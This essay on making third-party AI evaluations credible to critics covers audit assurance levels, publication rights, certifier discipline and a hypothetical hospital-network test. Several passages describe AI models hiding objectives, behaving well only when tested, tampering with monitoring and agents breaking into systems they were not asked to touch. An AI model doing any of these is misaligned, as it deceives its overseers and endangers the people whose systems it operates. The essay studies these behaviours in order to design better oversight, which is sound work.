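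The share of people who fully trusted election results was about 5 percentage points higher in the first group. The gain was similar for results in their own state and nationwide, and it appeared to last for a month in a follow-up survey. Participants read the message and rated their trust in the same survey, and only the turnout figures came from official records, although Cao and Athey call this a field experiment.

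About 12% of those assigned the message quit before the end, compared with less than 1% of the others. This difference could have produced much of the gain. Suppose 30% of people would have reported full trust anyway, and everyone who quit came from the other 70%. The share reporting full trust among those who remained would then rise to 34%, even if the message persuaded no one. Cao and Athey calculated how far such extreme cases could change the results, and reported that their findings still held.

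The 1.4-point drop in turnout was concentrated among Republicans, especially the roughly 1,500 who saw Democrats as less of a threat. In that group, 59.5% of those assigned the message voted, compared with 66.1% of the rest of the group. Cao and Athey suggest that these voters felt less need to turn out once they trusted the system and expected their party to win. If AI users reacted similarly, a believable pass might lead them to supervise their agents less closely, which would be most dangerous if the pass was false.

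Observers also need to understand what they see. In Detroit in November 2020, Republican observers alleged in sworn statements that there was fraud at the center that counted absentee ballots. A judge found that they had misinterpreted what they saw, and noted that they had missed a session explaining the process. Observers of an AI evaluation would probably need more training than such a session provides.

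### Agreeing on the test beforehand

A verifier who sets the pass mark after seeing the results can usually find one that the system meets. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found evidence of a similar problem in large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had begun to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop.

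Researchers who disagree sometimes design a study together, which psychologists call *adversarial collaboration*. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached opposite conclusions about whether people try harder to reach goals they helped set. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they ran joint experiments, published in 1988, and traced much of the conflict to differences in the instructions they had given participants. Erez had told people their goals, while Latham had also explained the reasons for them.

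Disputes about AI may be harder to settle this way. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither group moved much toward the other. They expected the answer to one of their best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 point. Even a test that both sides helped to design may therefore settle a narrow question without changing anyone's general view of AI.

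### The right to publish

A verifier's right to publish can mean less if the company under review can block or edit the findings. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither.

METR has since obtained better terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and that the company says it can't veto their findings. Anthropic can still require redactions within predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them. The earlier review relied only on the company's risk report and was published in full. METR's November assessment was based on much deeper access, but most of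 its best evidence was redacted. Critics should therefore ask who decides what is secret, as well as whether the developer has a veto.

Verifiers can also announce each evaluation when it begins. If everyone knows a report is due in March, a developer can't withhold an unfavorable one without people noticing. But a developer that gives access voluntarily may refuse to work with a verifier who insists on complete freedom to publish.

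### Consequences for developers and verifiers

Passing a check means little if nobody fails it. For years TRUSTe sold websites a seal certifying their privacy practices. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. TRUSTe seldom took a seal away, so a dubious site could buy one to look respectable with little risk of losing it. In 2014 the company settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised.

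Heavier consequences for failing a test make a pass more meaningful, but they also give the developer more reason to press for a lenient test. If failing could delay a major product, a company might fight harder over the choice of verifier. Strong penalties are therefore safest where the developer doesn't control that choice.

Verifiers can face penalties too, though these can backfire. Credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that collapsed in 2008, and in 2010 Congress made the agencies easier to sue. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that the agencies then issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and that their downgrades gave investors less information. An AI evaluator afraid of lawsuits might similarly fail safe models or refuse the work. It might be better to make evaluators liable for departing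 from an agreed procedure than for every harm a model later causes.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits of AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence people can place in their conclusions.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
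| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model's responses and a little internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the system's inner workings, company records and staff | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
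| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high assurance level doesn't mean that the company is safe. Someone who sees "AAL-3" in a headline could easily miss this.

The deeper access at higher levels can matter a great deal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only ask the model questions and read its answers, much as at AAL-1, failed.

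Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Below AAL-3, the company may pay its own auditors, so the audits that are now feasible would not satisfy a skeptic who distrusts auditors paid by the company. They concede that even AAL-3 would not be enough in very high-stakes situations for someone who believes the company would exploit any chance to deceive.

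### Certificates and professional discipline

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that careful companies can't reliably prove to outsiders that they are careful. Buyers who can't tell good AI systems from well-marketed ones discount every company's claims, a problem the economist George Akerlof described as a "market for lemons". A company that admits weaknesses can lose out to a rival that stays silent.

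One proposed solution is an independent certificate based on what a system does in actual use. This would partly address Power's complaint that auditors examine procedures instead of outcomes, and it would be harder for a model to behave well only during the check. But evidence from actual use comes too late to prevent a disaster soon after release. The TRUSTe case also shows that a certificate means little unless somebody disciplines the certifier.

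*Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, published by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by technology companies, deals with professional discipline. It recommends public registers of the people and firms who check AI systems, channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and publication of disciplinary outcomes. It also recommends requiring verifiers to carry professional indemnity insurance once the insurance market is ready. Insurance would help injured clients collect compensation, but it would spare careless verifiers some of the cost unless insurers charged them more.

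*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which affected communities have a larger part. Outside experts are meant to interview everyone from a system's managers to the people it affects, then score the system against a rubric written in advance. The researchers tried the process on a document-tagging tool at a private company and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the process is usable and finds problems, but this evidence does not show that it makes anyone trust the result.

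### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026) set out five principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that government agencies or organizations they license would have to test frontier models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a model's commercial release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions to prevent arbitrary and secretive judgments.

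Every frontier company would also have to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. In September, Amodei (2026) had described their job in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of its models and training process.

Anthropic has started to do this voluntarily, but it chose the evaluators, who include METR, the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. A law may take much longer. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump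 administration would veto any AI regulation.

The table compares the three most detailed proposals with the features described earlier.

| Feature | Brundage and colleagues | Partnership on AI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics help choose the verifier or tests | No role in the four levels | Not a key recommendation | Government does the testing or licenses the testers |
| Opponents observe | No, though AAL-4 uses several independently selected teams | Not a key recommendation | Evaluators work inside companies but need not be critics |
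| Pass mark fixed in advance | Auditors define criteria, but a level is not a pass mark | Professional standards for verifiers, not for models | Risk must not be "unacceptable" |
| Verifier publishes freely | Public may get a summary or redacted report | Not a key recommendation | Key sensitive information goes to evaluators or regulators |
| Failures have consequences | Conclusions lapse when their assumptions no longer hold | Public discipline of verifiers | Government can block release, training or internal use |
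| Verifier is liable | Can lose accreditation, with some legal protection for good-faith work | Insurance and possible removal from the register | Not one of the five principles |

Amodei's plan has the strongest consequences for developers, and Partnership on AI offers the most on disciplining verifiers. None of the three gives a developer's critics a formal role in the check.

### An evaluation its critics could accept

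In a hypothetical case, a developer called Larkfield wants hospitals to let its new model maintain their computer networks. The Hospital Security Forum, an association of people who protect those networks, has advised its members to refuse. It fears the model will break into systems it was never asked to touch, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

Larkfield first plans an ordinary evaluation. A firm it has hired will run 300 scenarios over three weeks and send Larkfield a draft report to approve. The Forum says that a pass would not change its advice, so the two sides negotiate a different check.

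They first set the pass mark. The Forum could accept a model that tried to enter a forbidden system in fewer than one in 1,000 sessions, because hospitals' own defenses should stop most attempts. Larkfield believes its model's true rate is one in 10,000. If passing required 3,000 sessions without an attempt, a model at the Forum's limit would pass only 5% of the time, but a model with the rate Larkfield estimates would fail 26% of the time by chance. They settle on 4,750 sessions with at most one attempt allowed, which keeps the chance of passing a model at the Forum's limit at 5% and cuts the chance of failing a model with Larkfield's rate to 8%.

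The Forum then picks the evaluator from a list of qualified firms that have done no recent work for Larkfield. Larkfield pays a fixed fee to a third party before testing starts, so it can't withhold the money after a bad result. Forum members write half the scenarios, based on real hospital networks, and the evaluator writes the rest. A public draw decides which scenarios are used.

Two Forum engineers watch the tests on a protected machine and can read every transcript. To find out whether the test can catch a bad model, a second firm trains several copies of the model to attempt break-ins and hide the attempts. The evaluator tests these copies alongside the real model without knowing which is which. If the evaluator passes any of the altered copies, the result is void.

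Before the first session, both sides sign an agreement on what will follow. The evaluator will publish its report on a fixed date, together with any objections from the observers, and a retired judge will rule on redactions. If the model fails, Larkfield won't sell it to hospitals until a new version passes. If it passes, the Forum will publicly withdraw its advice. The evaluator must compensate hospitals for any harm caused by its departures from the agreed procedure, and it carries insurance for this.

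Suppose a Forum member is 30% sure that the model is as safe as Larkfield says, and thinks that otherwise it is at the Forum's limit. If the member also thinks there is a 30% chance that the evaluator is honest, a pass on the 4,750-session test should raise the member's confidence in Larkfield's claim only to 37%. If the new arrangements raised the member's estimate of the evaluator's honesty to 90%, a pass should raise that confidence to 73%. No experiment shows whether real critics would change their estimate of honesty that much.

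### What it would cost and how it could fail

Negotiating the terms, writing scenarios and training observers could stretch a three-week evaluation to three or four months. By then Larkfield might have a newer model, though it could use the same agreement and the remaining scenarios for that one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even an audit of a few weeks can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. This one might well cost more than $1 million. Somebody would also have to pay the critics for their time without appearing to buy their approval.

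The observers would have to protect Larkfield's secrets, so they could tell Forum members that they were satisfied but not always why. They might also lack the right expertise, since people who defend hospital networks know what an attack looks like but may not know how to draw out a model's hidden behavior. If the model detected that the scenarios were tests, it could behave well in all of them, whoever wrote them. The altered copies would reveal this weakness only if the second firm had trained some of them to misbehave only outside tests.

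Some critics would never agree to a pass mark. No evaluation of break-ins could answer people who think nobody should build such models, because they object to more than the quality of the evidence. Others might keep adding demands to delay a release. The two sides could set a deadline, after which the evaluator would go ahead and publish each side's last proposal, so the public could judge who had been unreasonable. Even if the Forum accepted a pass, rival critics might accuse it of selling out, and the result might persuade few people outside its membership.

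A developer could also invite critics in and give them nothing important to decide. Larkfield might let the Forum write scenarios but only for tasks the model does well, or advertise a pass on hospital networks as proof that its critics consider the model safe. The agreement should therefore specify the wording of any public claim and let the Forum withdraw at any time, with no confidentiality clause to stop it from explaining why it left.
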